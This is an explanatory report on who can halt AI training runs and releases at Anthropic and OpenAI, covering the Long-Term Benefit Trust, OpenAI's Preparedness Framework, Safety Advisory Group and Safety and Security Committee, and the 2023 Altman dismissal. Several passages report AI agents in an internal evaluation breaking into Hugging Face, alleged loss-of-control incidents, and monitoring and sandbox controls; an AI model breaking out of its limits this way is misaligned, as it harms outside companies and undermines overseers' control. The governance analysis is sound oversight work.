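In version 3.2, on 29 April 2026, Anthropic added the power to request reviews, the approval of reviewers and the formal duty to brief the Trust. The Trust can also decide on its own that a published Risk Report omits information that matters for judging the risk. If the report covers a model past the automated R&D threshold, that decision makes an external review compulsory.

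These rights do not ordinarily delay a decision, because the board and the Trust learn of it only after the CEO and RSO have made it. Work can go ahead while the directors and trustees read about the decision and during any external review. Directors who object can use their general authority over the company to reverse the decision, but the trustees would have to persuade the directors to do so.

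The marginal risk rule is different because the decision needs approval from both the board and the Trust. If Anthropic judges industry-wide risk to be high and relies even partly on marginal risk analysis to justify proceeding, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of competitors in its Risk Report and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk analysis plays a "major role" in the decision, either the board or the Trust can block the report by refusing approval or failing to agree.

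This veto has two gaps. A Risk Report covers models that are already in public use, and the policy does not specify whether Anthropic must withdraw such a model if the Trust refuses its approval. The company may also publish a separate analysis of a new model between reports, and the policy does not require the Trust to approve those analyses. A model might therefore be on sale for months before the trustees vote on a report covering it.

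The Trust's veto also depends on a policy that the board can change without the Trust's agreement, so the directors could remove the veto. The trustees could respond by replacing directors, if they acted in time.

### Stopping a run against the chief executive's wishes

According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the Trust's powers in the prospectus do not include dismissing Amodei. The prospectus also gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. If they believed a training run was dangerous and Amodei would not end it, they would have to work through the directors they elect, who could instruct him to stop the run and replace him if he refused.

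Those directors can disagree with the trustees, since a director owes loyalty to the company and not to whoever elected them. The trustees' remaining option is to remove an unwilling director and elect someone else. On a board of seven with four directors elected by the Trust, removing one could backfire by leaving a three-three split until the replacement arrives. Mowshowitz also cautions that one of the Trust's seats is "trickier" than the rest, which matters a great deal when the majority is a single vote.

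Nobody has tried this route, so any estimate of how long it would take is rough. The quick case below assumes that everyone can be reached right away and that the Trust's directors agree. In the slow case, the trustees have to replace at least one director and the board has to dismiss the chief executive.

| Step | Quick case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees learn of the danger | 1 day | Up to 6 months, if nobody raises it before the next Risk Report |
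| Trustees agree to seek a stop | 1–2 days | 1–2 weeks |
| A majority of directors is ready to support it | 1 day | 2 weeks to 4 months |
| Board meets and votes | 1–2 days | 1 week |
| Staff end the run | Hours | 1–3 days, including the CEO's dismissal |

The quick case takes about four to six days, while in the slow case the trustees need one to five months from the day they learn of the danger. The four-month figure for finding a director is based on the vacancy Kreps left in May. That seat was still open on 7 October, so a search could take longer. The trustees could presumably move faster in an emergency, particularly if they kept a list of people ready to serve. With cooperative directors, they could end a pretraining run that had months left, but they could not stop agents already attacking another company's computers.

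The first step may be the hardest to shorten. Anthropic must brief the Trust regularly, but the policy does not set an interval or require an immediate warning when a training run produces a frightening result. The charter in force before the listing did require advance notice of certain actions. Loops gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares, and supposes that the notice lets the Trust's directors intervene. Its examples do not include starting or continuing a training run.

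### Whether the Trust has been tested

The Trust has elected directors. It has probably also approved METR as an external reviewer, because METR reviewed the August Risk Report and the policy by then required the Trust to approve any external reviewer. The published accounts of Anthropic's governance do not mention the Trust ever removing a director, demanding a review or blocking a Risk Report.

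The Trust's defenders can answer that a power may have an effect without being used. If Amodei knows that the trustees can change the board, he has a reason to settle their objections before they become public. That may have happened, but outsiders would also see no dispute if the trustees had never objected to anything, so the lack of a public dispute is weak evidence for either view.

The question is harder to settle because the trust agreement and the Voting Agreement are not public. loops urged Anthropic to publish both and thought the listing might lead it to do so. The case for publication is strong, because people who rely on the Trust as a check need to know who can override it and how quickly. Anthropic might reply that it has already disclosed more about its control structure than most private companies do, which is probably true but does not answer a question about one particular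 power.

The long vacancy on the board is more informative than the absence of a public confrontation. The trustees could have restored their majority among the sitting directors by filling Kreps's seat, without challenging anyone. They left it open for more than four months, during which METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its automated R&D threshold. They may have had good reasons, such as a careful search or a candidate who withdrew. But during those months, the Trust could not have halted a training run without the support of at least one director it had not elected.

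## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, management and board committee

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision on a dangerous model. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the decision and can delay a release. The SSC is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. Unlike Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's rules do not require a second person's approval, so the chief executive can proceed unless the directors step in.

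### Which rules apply

OpenAI sets out these roles in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. It published a beta version in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the document, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the rewrite to OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, which was then nearing the framework's highest threshold for cyber capability.

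OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by late November. Its 1 September post, *Path to Astra*, still linked to the April 2025 version, so that version presumably remains in force.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The new document covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework covers much larger harms, starting at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

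The newer document adds little about who can stop a model. It covers OpenAI's released models and only some internal use, and it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for deployment decisions. It describes an incident response plan in which response teams investigate incidents and contain them if necessary, but it does not specify who on those teams may end a training run.

### One model, from test results to a decision

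Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test models for dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented route to such harm. A coding agent would reach High in cybersecurity if, for example, it could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

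Staff first run automated tests and set the scores that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold. They test a version of the agent that almost never refuses on safety grounds, since an attacker might find a way around the refusals. The results go to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. The SAG can decide whether the agent has crossed the threshold, or it can recommend deeper study, such as expert testing or an assessment by an outside laboratory. It considers all the evidence together, so a test score does not automatically determine its conclusion.

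If the SAG rates the agent High, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the agent could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. The SAG can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI asks the SAG to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is sensible when limiting access would solve the problem, but it means that a member who wants a complete halt has to explain why nothing milder would work.

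The SAG sends its recommendation to OpenAI Leadership, which the framework defines as the CEO or a person the CEO designates. Leadership is responsible for "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks", and may approve or reject the SAG's advice. It may also decide without the SAG, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". If the SAG spent a month reviewing the coding agent's safeguards, Altman could release the agent before the review was finished. The SAG's approval is therefore not required, and the SAG has no authority to stop a release.

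Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and chair, and it can renew the members' one-year terms. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so the chair could recommend releasing the agent even if most members opposed it.

The directors can intervene after management decides. The SSC gets "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can require reports from Leadership. If necessary, "the Board may reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action". The framework does not require a release to wait for the SSC's review, so management might already have carried out a decision by the time the directors reverse it. They could still close access to a model on OpenAI's own servers, but they could not recall published weights.

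If management overruled the SAG, outsiders might never learn of it. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for releasing a major model and the scope and results of its tests, but it has not promised to publish the SAG's recommendation. Employees can request a summary that includes the recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information.

### What OpenAI changed in 2025

The power of the board to reverse a decision was already in the beta version that OpenAI (2023) published, in the same words. Several arrangements that would help the board to use it changed:

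| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | CEO or a delegate | CEO or a delegate |
| Board's power | May reverse a decision or order a different course | May reverse a decision or order a different course |
| Information for directors | Monthly reports, and a copy of each case the SAG sends to management | "Visibility into processes", and reports when they ask |
| Choice of SAG members | Leadership, after consulting the board | Leadership |
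| Testing during training | Before, during and after, including whenever effective computing power more than doubles | At a suitable point, if forecasts suggest a severe risk before release |
| Sudden risks | The Preparedness team can request a fast track | "We" can request a fast track |
| Safety drills | At least once a year, as a recommended minimum | Lower priority |

Directors can only reverse a decision they know about. The 2023 version required the SAG's chair to share each case with the board when sending it to Leadership, so the directors would have seen the advice as soon as Altman did. The 2025 version does not require this. Management may still brief the directors promptly, but the directors now depend more on management's willingness to do so.

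The change to testing matters most for training runs. The beta's doubling rule led to a series of tests during a large run, and OpenAI could consider pausing after each one. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI normally tests before deployment and chooses an earlier checkpoint only if it already expects a problem, so a capability that nobody forecast could go unnoticed for longer.

Both versions include a fast track for risks that develop rapidly. The SAG handles the report urgently, and its chair coordinates with Leadership "for immediate reaction as needed". Neither version sets a deadline or automatically stops the work while the SAG deliberates. In the 2023 version, the Preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks, could request the fast track. The later version uses "we" instead, which could mean that anyone may request it or that nobody in particular has to.

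According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team remains. If the report is right, OpenAI has broken up the group originally responsible for warning of dangers, although other staff may have taken over the work.

The SAG's advice also depends on how much time those staff have. When the 2025 framework came out, OpenAI had reportedly shortened its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* recounts that Johannes Heidecke, who then led preparedness, answered that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Automated tests make frequent releases easier to check, but the hardest cases still need human experts, who take longer.

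OpenAI said it gave drills a lower priority because it was moving to continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards to find weaknesses. Red-teaming is probably the better test of whether a safeguard works, but it does not test whether an engineer who sees something alarming knows whom to call, or whether the person they call will halt an expensive run. OpenAI originally wanted drills to build that "muscle memory" and to prepare staff for pressure from the company's business and culture.

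### The duty to halt at the Critical threshold

At the Critical threshold, the Preparedness Framework comes closest to requiring OpenAI to stop training. The company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

A model reaches the Critical level for AI self-improvement if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this by either an agent that works as a superhuman research scientist or a model that brings about a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is an improvement like that from its o1 model to o3, made in four weeks. Anthropic's comparable threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. The two companies measure from different baselines, but a fivefold acceleration is a much later warning than a twofold one.

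OpenAI may reach the self-improvement threshold soon. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had just joined OpenAI's non-profit board, cited a company forecast that OpenAI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, or by about March 2028. He called his own forecast extremely uncertain and thought it could take from several months to several years (Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*).

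In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026 it decided that Astra might have reached that threshold, and on 1 September it confirmed this, apparently without having published the update. Instead, OpenAI described the safeguards required for Critical models in the post announcing Astra's status.

Some development continued in between. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that by 19 August some Astra training and evaluations met the company's new security standards, while a significant number of other workloads remained on hold. OpenAI can defend this under its own framework, because on 7 August it had found only that Astra might be at Critical, and because the duty to halt ends once the company has specified suitable safeguards.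 But the framework leaves management, advised by the SAG, to judge both whether a model is at Critical and whether the safeguards are suitable. It does not require the board to agree that they are suitable before development resumes.

OpenAI can also lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the release and the lack of comparable safeguards, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Unlike Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's framework has no special approval rule for marginal risk arguments like this one, so the chief executive could make the change under the ordinary procedure.

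### The committee and what the attorneys general obtained

The SSC became an independent board committee in September 2024. OpenAI named Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Management would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee, "along with the full board", would have the authority to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. This wording left it unclear whether the committee could delay a release without the rest of the board.

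In 2025 OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation under the non-profit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, both supervise charities and could have gone to court to oppose the plan. They let it proceed in October 2025 in return for commitments. On safety, the main ones were:

- The SSC stays a committee of the non-profit.
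- It can require safeguards, up to halting the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- Its chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, whose meetings the chair may attend as an observer.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

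The SSC can halt a release even when OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. This matters because management, advised by the SAG, decides whether a model has crossed those thresholds. Without this power, the SSC could do little if management wrongly classified a model as safe.

The rule about the mission is stricter than ordinary public benefit corporation law. Its practical effect is limited, however, because a director may sincerely believe that a fast release serves OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

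In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general and one of the officials who negotiated this arrangement, said that there had been 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", including the one in July in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. He also accused OpenAI of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). These are allegations and do not show that the SSC neglected its duties, but they raise the question of what the committee knew about the incidents and when.

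### A critic joins the committee

Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC in September 2026. He had worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026). Christiano is a non-voting observer on the company's own board, according to Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

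When Christiano took the post, he warned that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, figures he gave as a rough statement of his beliefs, not the output of a model. He also wrote that developers can do a good deal unilaterally, including slowing development as necessary. The SSC now has a member who can assess alignment evidence himself and has publicly accepted that a slowdown may be needed, but he cannot stop training or a release on his own.

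He asked the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", a standard that is hard to apply to the SSC. The committee is not publicly known to have blocked a release, a training run or an internal deployment. As with Anthropic's Trust, the lack of a public dispute is weak evidence about how much influence the committee has.

The SSC's part in the release of Astra is similarly unclear. Drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, Сизов (2026) writes in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that the SSC has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra. That fits the power the attorneys general obtained, but the Preparedness Framework gives "all final decisions" to Leadership. Both can be true if management decides and the committee can veto. Сизов does not report whether the SSC voted on Astra or set any conditions. He does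 report that Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's safety incidents, and that OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about Kolter's view of the company's approach.

Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Astra's planned successor, and management explained the decision. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, described the model's failures to the Wall Street Journal, and Altman treated the decision as a normal part of business (Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*).

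### Releases, training runs and internal use

The SSC's explicit power to halt concerns releases. Its oversight is broader, since OpenAI gave it the safety and security processes that guide both development and deployment. For anything short of a release, the directors would have to rely mainly on the board's power to reverse decisions under the Preparedness Framework, or on their general authority over the company:

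| What OpenAI wants to do | How directors could stop it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Release a model to the public | The SSC can require safeguards or halt the release | The release need not wait for the SSC's review |
| Give staff a much more capable agent | The framework covers major agents used only internally, so the board may reverse the decision | The SSC's power to halt refers to releases |
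| Train a model at the Critical threshold | The framework requires safeguards during development, so the board may reverse a decision to continue | Management decides whether the model is at Critical |
| Train a model below Critical | The board could use its general authority | The framework may produce no decision for it to review |

The framework was also written before the restructuring, when "OpenAI's board" meant the non-profit's board. There are now two boards, the Foundation's and the company's. The Foundation's board can remove the company's directors, who can give orders to the chief executive, but this takes longer than a direct instruction to stop. The non-profit's board has dismissed a chief executive once, in 2023, when it removed Altman, who returned a few days later.

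The gap in the table's last row matters because a model can do harm before anyone proposes to release it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation. A committee that reviews only finished models awaiting release would have had no reason to meet before the break-in.

### Safety reviews between stages

OpenAI has since added approval points earlier in a model's life. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides the process into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

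The reviewers look for different protections at each stage. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust the model to behave well, so it relies mostly on monitoring and on sandboxes, which restrict what the model can reach. It trains frontier models without live internet access. During internal deployment, employees can let the model use the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. At this stage, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, controls built into the surrounding system and real-time monitoring.

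The review before a model moves from research to internal deployment may therefore matter most for loss of control, because the model then gains access to the company's own systems. Yet OpenAI says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC, which allows staff to settle a review without consulting either body. OpenAI may have chosen this wording because the new procedure generates far more decisions than a group of senior leaders could handle, most of them routine. But it has not published a rule for which decisions must go to the SAG. The Preparedness Framework still requires SAG review for the deployments it covers, including those of major new internal agents, so the most important cases should reach the SAG.

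OpenAI also requires every research job in which a model acts as an agent to have a link to an approved safety case, according to Raj (2026) in *Stopped in 35 secs*. This means approval applies to individual experiments rather than whole models, and a researcher without an approved case should not start. Raj does not identify who approves the cases or who can overrule that person. Mowshowitz was unsure whether OpenAI's plan for safety cases in training would be enough, but thought that fully implementing it would put the company "miles ahead" of current practice.

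Staff below the chief executive can also stop work under the monitoring rules that OpenAI introduced in August. An alert that suggests a model has violated a critical security boundary goes to safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Help Net Security reports that this procedure applied to reinforcement learning runs and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol, and later to all use of Astra with tools.

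If the teams are still uncertain after half an hour, they should stop. They do not need to prove that the model is dangerous, or wait for Altman, the SAG or the board, so this may be a more useful power than any the SAG has. It is less clear what happens if the research team objects, since its members may lose work or miss a deadline. The teams are expected to stop, but that is weaker than a guarantee that nobody will punish them for a false alarm.

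Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said the tightened security standards also block work by default. Until a training run meets them, she said, "people are unable to proceed with their workloads" (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). This gives a researcher in a hurry a reason to help fix the safeguards, because arguing with the safety team will not restart the job. Management still sets the standards and can change them.

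### Should the chief executive be able to overrule the advisers?

Critics can object that the SAG studies the evidence but Altman decides whether to accept the remaining risk. He is also responsible for revenue and for competing with other companies, and he chooses the SAG's members. If he rejects the SAG's advice, it has no right to delay the release while it appeals to the SSC. A member who resists too often may not be reappointed after a year.

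There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision to one person. Everyone knows who is responsible if a release goes wrong, whereas committee members can blame each other. The SAG may be mistaken, or give too little weight to the benefits of a model that would help defenders fix their software. The rule against filibustering also lets the chief executive halt a model without waiting for the SAG to meet.

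Giving the SAG a veto might change little while the chief executive appoints its chair, because a chief executive determined to release models could choose someone who would never use the veto. For the veto to have much effect, someone else, such as the SSC, would have to appoint the chair or approve the chair's dismissal.

The need for speed is a better reason to let one person stop work on a model than to let one person go ahead with it. In an emergency, a company wants any responsible person to be able to halt the work, but a release can usually wait a few days for another opinion. OpenAI could keep one accountable decision-maker and still require that any rejection of the SAG's safety advice go to the SSC before the release. A mistaken objection would then cause a short delay, and the SSC could act before customers had the model. This would not be a large change for OpenAI, whose 2023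 rules already sent the SAG's advice to the board and management at the same time.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. This is good evidence that staff can influence Altman's decisions, even when those decisions hurt the company. But Altman agreed with holding the model back, so the case doesn't show whether anyone could have overruled him. No public case shows what happens when the Safety Advisory Group recommends against a release that the chief executive wants.

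## The Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board and the 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and took him back five days later. Their distrust of him partly concerned the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review new models before release. Former insiders have alleged that Microsoft bypassed the DSB at least once, and that Altman misinformed OpenAI's directors about what the DSB had approved.

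### How the joint board worked

Microsoft and OpenAI have worked together since 2019. OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and both companies could offer the same model to customers, OpenAI through ChatGPT and Microsoft through products such as Bing. A review at OpenAI alone would have missed whatever Microsoft did with the model. In a paper for the UK AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) dates the Deployment Safety Board's processes to 2021 and explains that, well before any law required it, the companies expected to need a thorough safety review before release.

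The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a DSB review before its first release or before "downstream deployment", which presumably includes building it into a product like Bing. Staff gave the DSB detailed documents on how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, and the review also examined what the model could do. Microsoft lists GPT-4 among several models that went through this process. After the DSB review, Microsoft ran its own safety review of the finished product, so it could still hold a product back even if the DSB had cleared the model.

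It is less clear whether OpenAI could hold back a Microsoft product. Neither company appears to have published the DSB's membership, how many seats each side had, or what happened if they disagreed. Microsoft's paper calls the process a review, but a Microsoft spokesman and a former OpenAI employee have both spoken of approval, so the DSB's approval was probably required. If so, a disagreement should have kept the model on hold. But the DSB would have needed Microsoft's cooperation to keep a model off Microsoft's machines.

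It is also unclear whether the DSB still exists. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it expected the process to evolve, and the two companies revised their agreement in 2025 and 2026. Public accounts attribute OpenAI's 2026 decisions on GPT-6 Astra and its successor to OpenAI's management or its Safety and Security Committee. The DSB may have lapsed or may still review models without either company mentioning it.

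### The test in India

Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024, made the best-known allegation about the DSB. He told the New York Times that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the DSB's approval for the test. The DSB learned of the test through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users and, by his account, did nothing to stop a wider rollout. Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which put shares worth about $1.7 million at risk. That is evidence of his sincerity, but he heard about the missing approval second-hand.

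Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, disputed the story, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it. The reference to a predecessor is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's paper, which dates the DSB's processes to 2021 and lists GPT-4 among the models reviewed. Perhaps the process began in 2021 and the board took its final form later.

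Microsoft had already given a partial explanation in February 2023. According to Semafor, it said that its chat tests in India began in late 2020 and used "earlier models". That could be true even if Microsoft switched to GPT-4 later. Fortune (2023) describes complaints from Indian users in November 2022, about two years after the tests began.

The New Yorker returned to the episode in April 2026. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, it reported that an OpenAI employee had pulled the director Tasha McCauley aside as she left a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, said the matter was "kind of completely ignored".

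Microsoft then confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Madhyamam does not quote the confirmation, so this claim deserves some caution. Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI had advised against the test, but that OpenAI's leaders did not know of the deployment at the time. Both could be true if the advice came from staff who did not know that Microsoft had gone ahead.

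If Microsoft did confirm the test, Shaw's denial was wrong on its central point. Microsoft could argue that a limited trial was not a release, but its own paper makes this difficult, because the review also covered downstream deployment and members of the public were using the product.

After the wider launch in February 2023, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. OpenAI had warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" responses before the launch, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*. The known harm was mostly embarrassment. But if both reports are right, Microsoft twice deployed against OpenAI's advice, so OpenAI had no veto in practice, whatever the DSB's rules were.

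### What Altman told the directors

Altman allegedly misreported the DSB's decisions to OpenAI's board in the winter of 2022. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says he told the directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, an AI safety researcher on the board, later learned that the DSB had approved only one.

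Hagey relied on insiders, and their account does not rule out an honest mistake. Altman could, for example, have thought that two features still under review were practically settled. The documents prepared for the DSB might show whether he made such a mistake, but neither company appears to have published them.

Even an honest mistake would show how much the directors depended on Altman to tell them what the DSB had decided. They could have fixed this by having the DSB send them its decisions directly. OpenAI's 2023 rules later placed a similar requirement on the chair of the Safety Advisory Group.

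The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, came up in court. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) recounts that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying the non-profit's mission. At the trial in Oakland in May 2026, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one.

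Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour as an expert witness, to assume this was true. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer concerns what directors should do if the allegation is true, and is not evidence that Altman misled anyone about GPT-4 Turbo or that the model needed a review.

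Former colleagues testified more directly about Altman's honesty in general. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports that Mira Murati, chief technology officer in 2023, described him as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". McCauley said in a recorded deposition, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

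The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The case was about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable mission, so the verdict does not settle what the DSB approved or whether GPT-4 Turbo required DSB review.

### Five days in November

In November 2023 the non-profit's board had six members: Altman, Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo of Quora. If the other four agreed, they could outvote Altman and Brockman.

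Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He gathered about 70 pages of Slack messages to show why Altman and Brockman should not run the company. Mowshowitz writes that Sutskever sent them as disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman.

McCauley grouped the directors' concerns as Altman's resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from OpenAI's senior leaders. The India test was among the warning signs, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Publicly, the directors said only that Altman had not been consistently candid with them.

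The main events were:

- **Friday 17 November.** The four directors dismissed Altman, made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair of the board. Brockman resigned from the company the same day. Altman flew home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile".
- **Saturday 18 and Sunday 19 November.** Investors and executives pressed for Altman's return. The directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch.
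- **Monday 20 November.** Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too.
- **Wednesday 22 November.** OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him.

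Altman says he was going to accept the dismissal until others fought back. Mowshowitz reads the New Yorker's account as suggesting that Altman played a more active role. Altman himself says his phone records show more than twelve hours of calls a day. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". On a call, the directors pressed Altman to admit a pattern of deception. People on the call remember him answering, "I can't change my personality". Altman does not recall saying this.

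More employees signed the staff letter than actively wanted Altman back. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then on OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, refused to sign. In an interview summarised in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said there was pressure to sign. He agreed that the directors should go, but objected that the letter did not ask for an independent board to replace them. Mowshowitz argues that many people probably signed to protect themselves, which makes the 95% support claimed for the letter close to meaningless. That seems too strong, because although signatures given under pressure are poor evidence of what people believed, the directors still had to take the threat to leave seriously.

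### The power to dismiss and the power to make it last

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman without consent from Microsoft, the staff or anyone else, and the dismissal took effect at once. Schizer told the jury that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among a non-profit board's most important responsibilities, and that the board may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated the events for OpenAI, concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, although it found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

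In practice, the directors could not make the dismissal last, because Altman's supporters could leave for Microsoft. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year, had the computing power to train large models and was offering Altman a team. If most of the staff had followed him, the directors would still have controlled OpenAI but would have had almost nobody to run it. The researchers could have resumed similar work at Microsoft, where OpenAI's directors had no authority. How quickly they did so would have depended partly on Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's code and models.

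For directors who wanted to stop a dangerous project, this outcome could be worse than leaving the chief executive in place. The work might pause while the team moved, but it could then continue without the non-profit's supervision.

When the directors dismissed Altman in 2023, they did not order a training run to end or a model to be withdrawn. WilmerHale found that their decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. According to McCauley's testimony and TechCrunch's account, safety played a larger role, because the directors doubted whether they were getting accurate information about safety reviews. The two versions are compatible if the directors mainly objected to being misled and thought they had been misled about safety, among other subjects.

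The episode is therefore weak evidence of how staff would respond to a narrower order. Employees who threatened to resign over the removal of a popular chief executive might well accept a two-week halt to one training run, especially if the directors showed them the test results.

### Poor execution or weak authority

The directors arguably lost because they handled the dismissal badly. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes a board that came to distrust Altman but failed to persuade executives and employees that he should go. The directors made one vague public charge and kept the supporting evidence private. They had no lasting successor ready and went through two interim chief executives in three days. When Sutskever changed sides, they also lost one of the four votes that had removed Altman.

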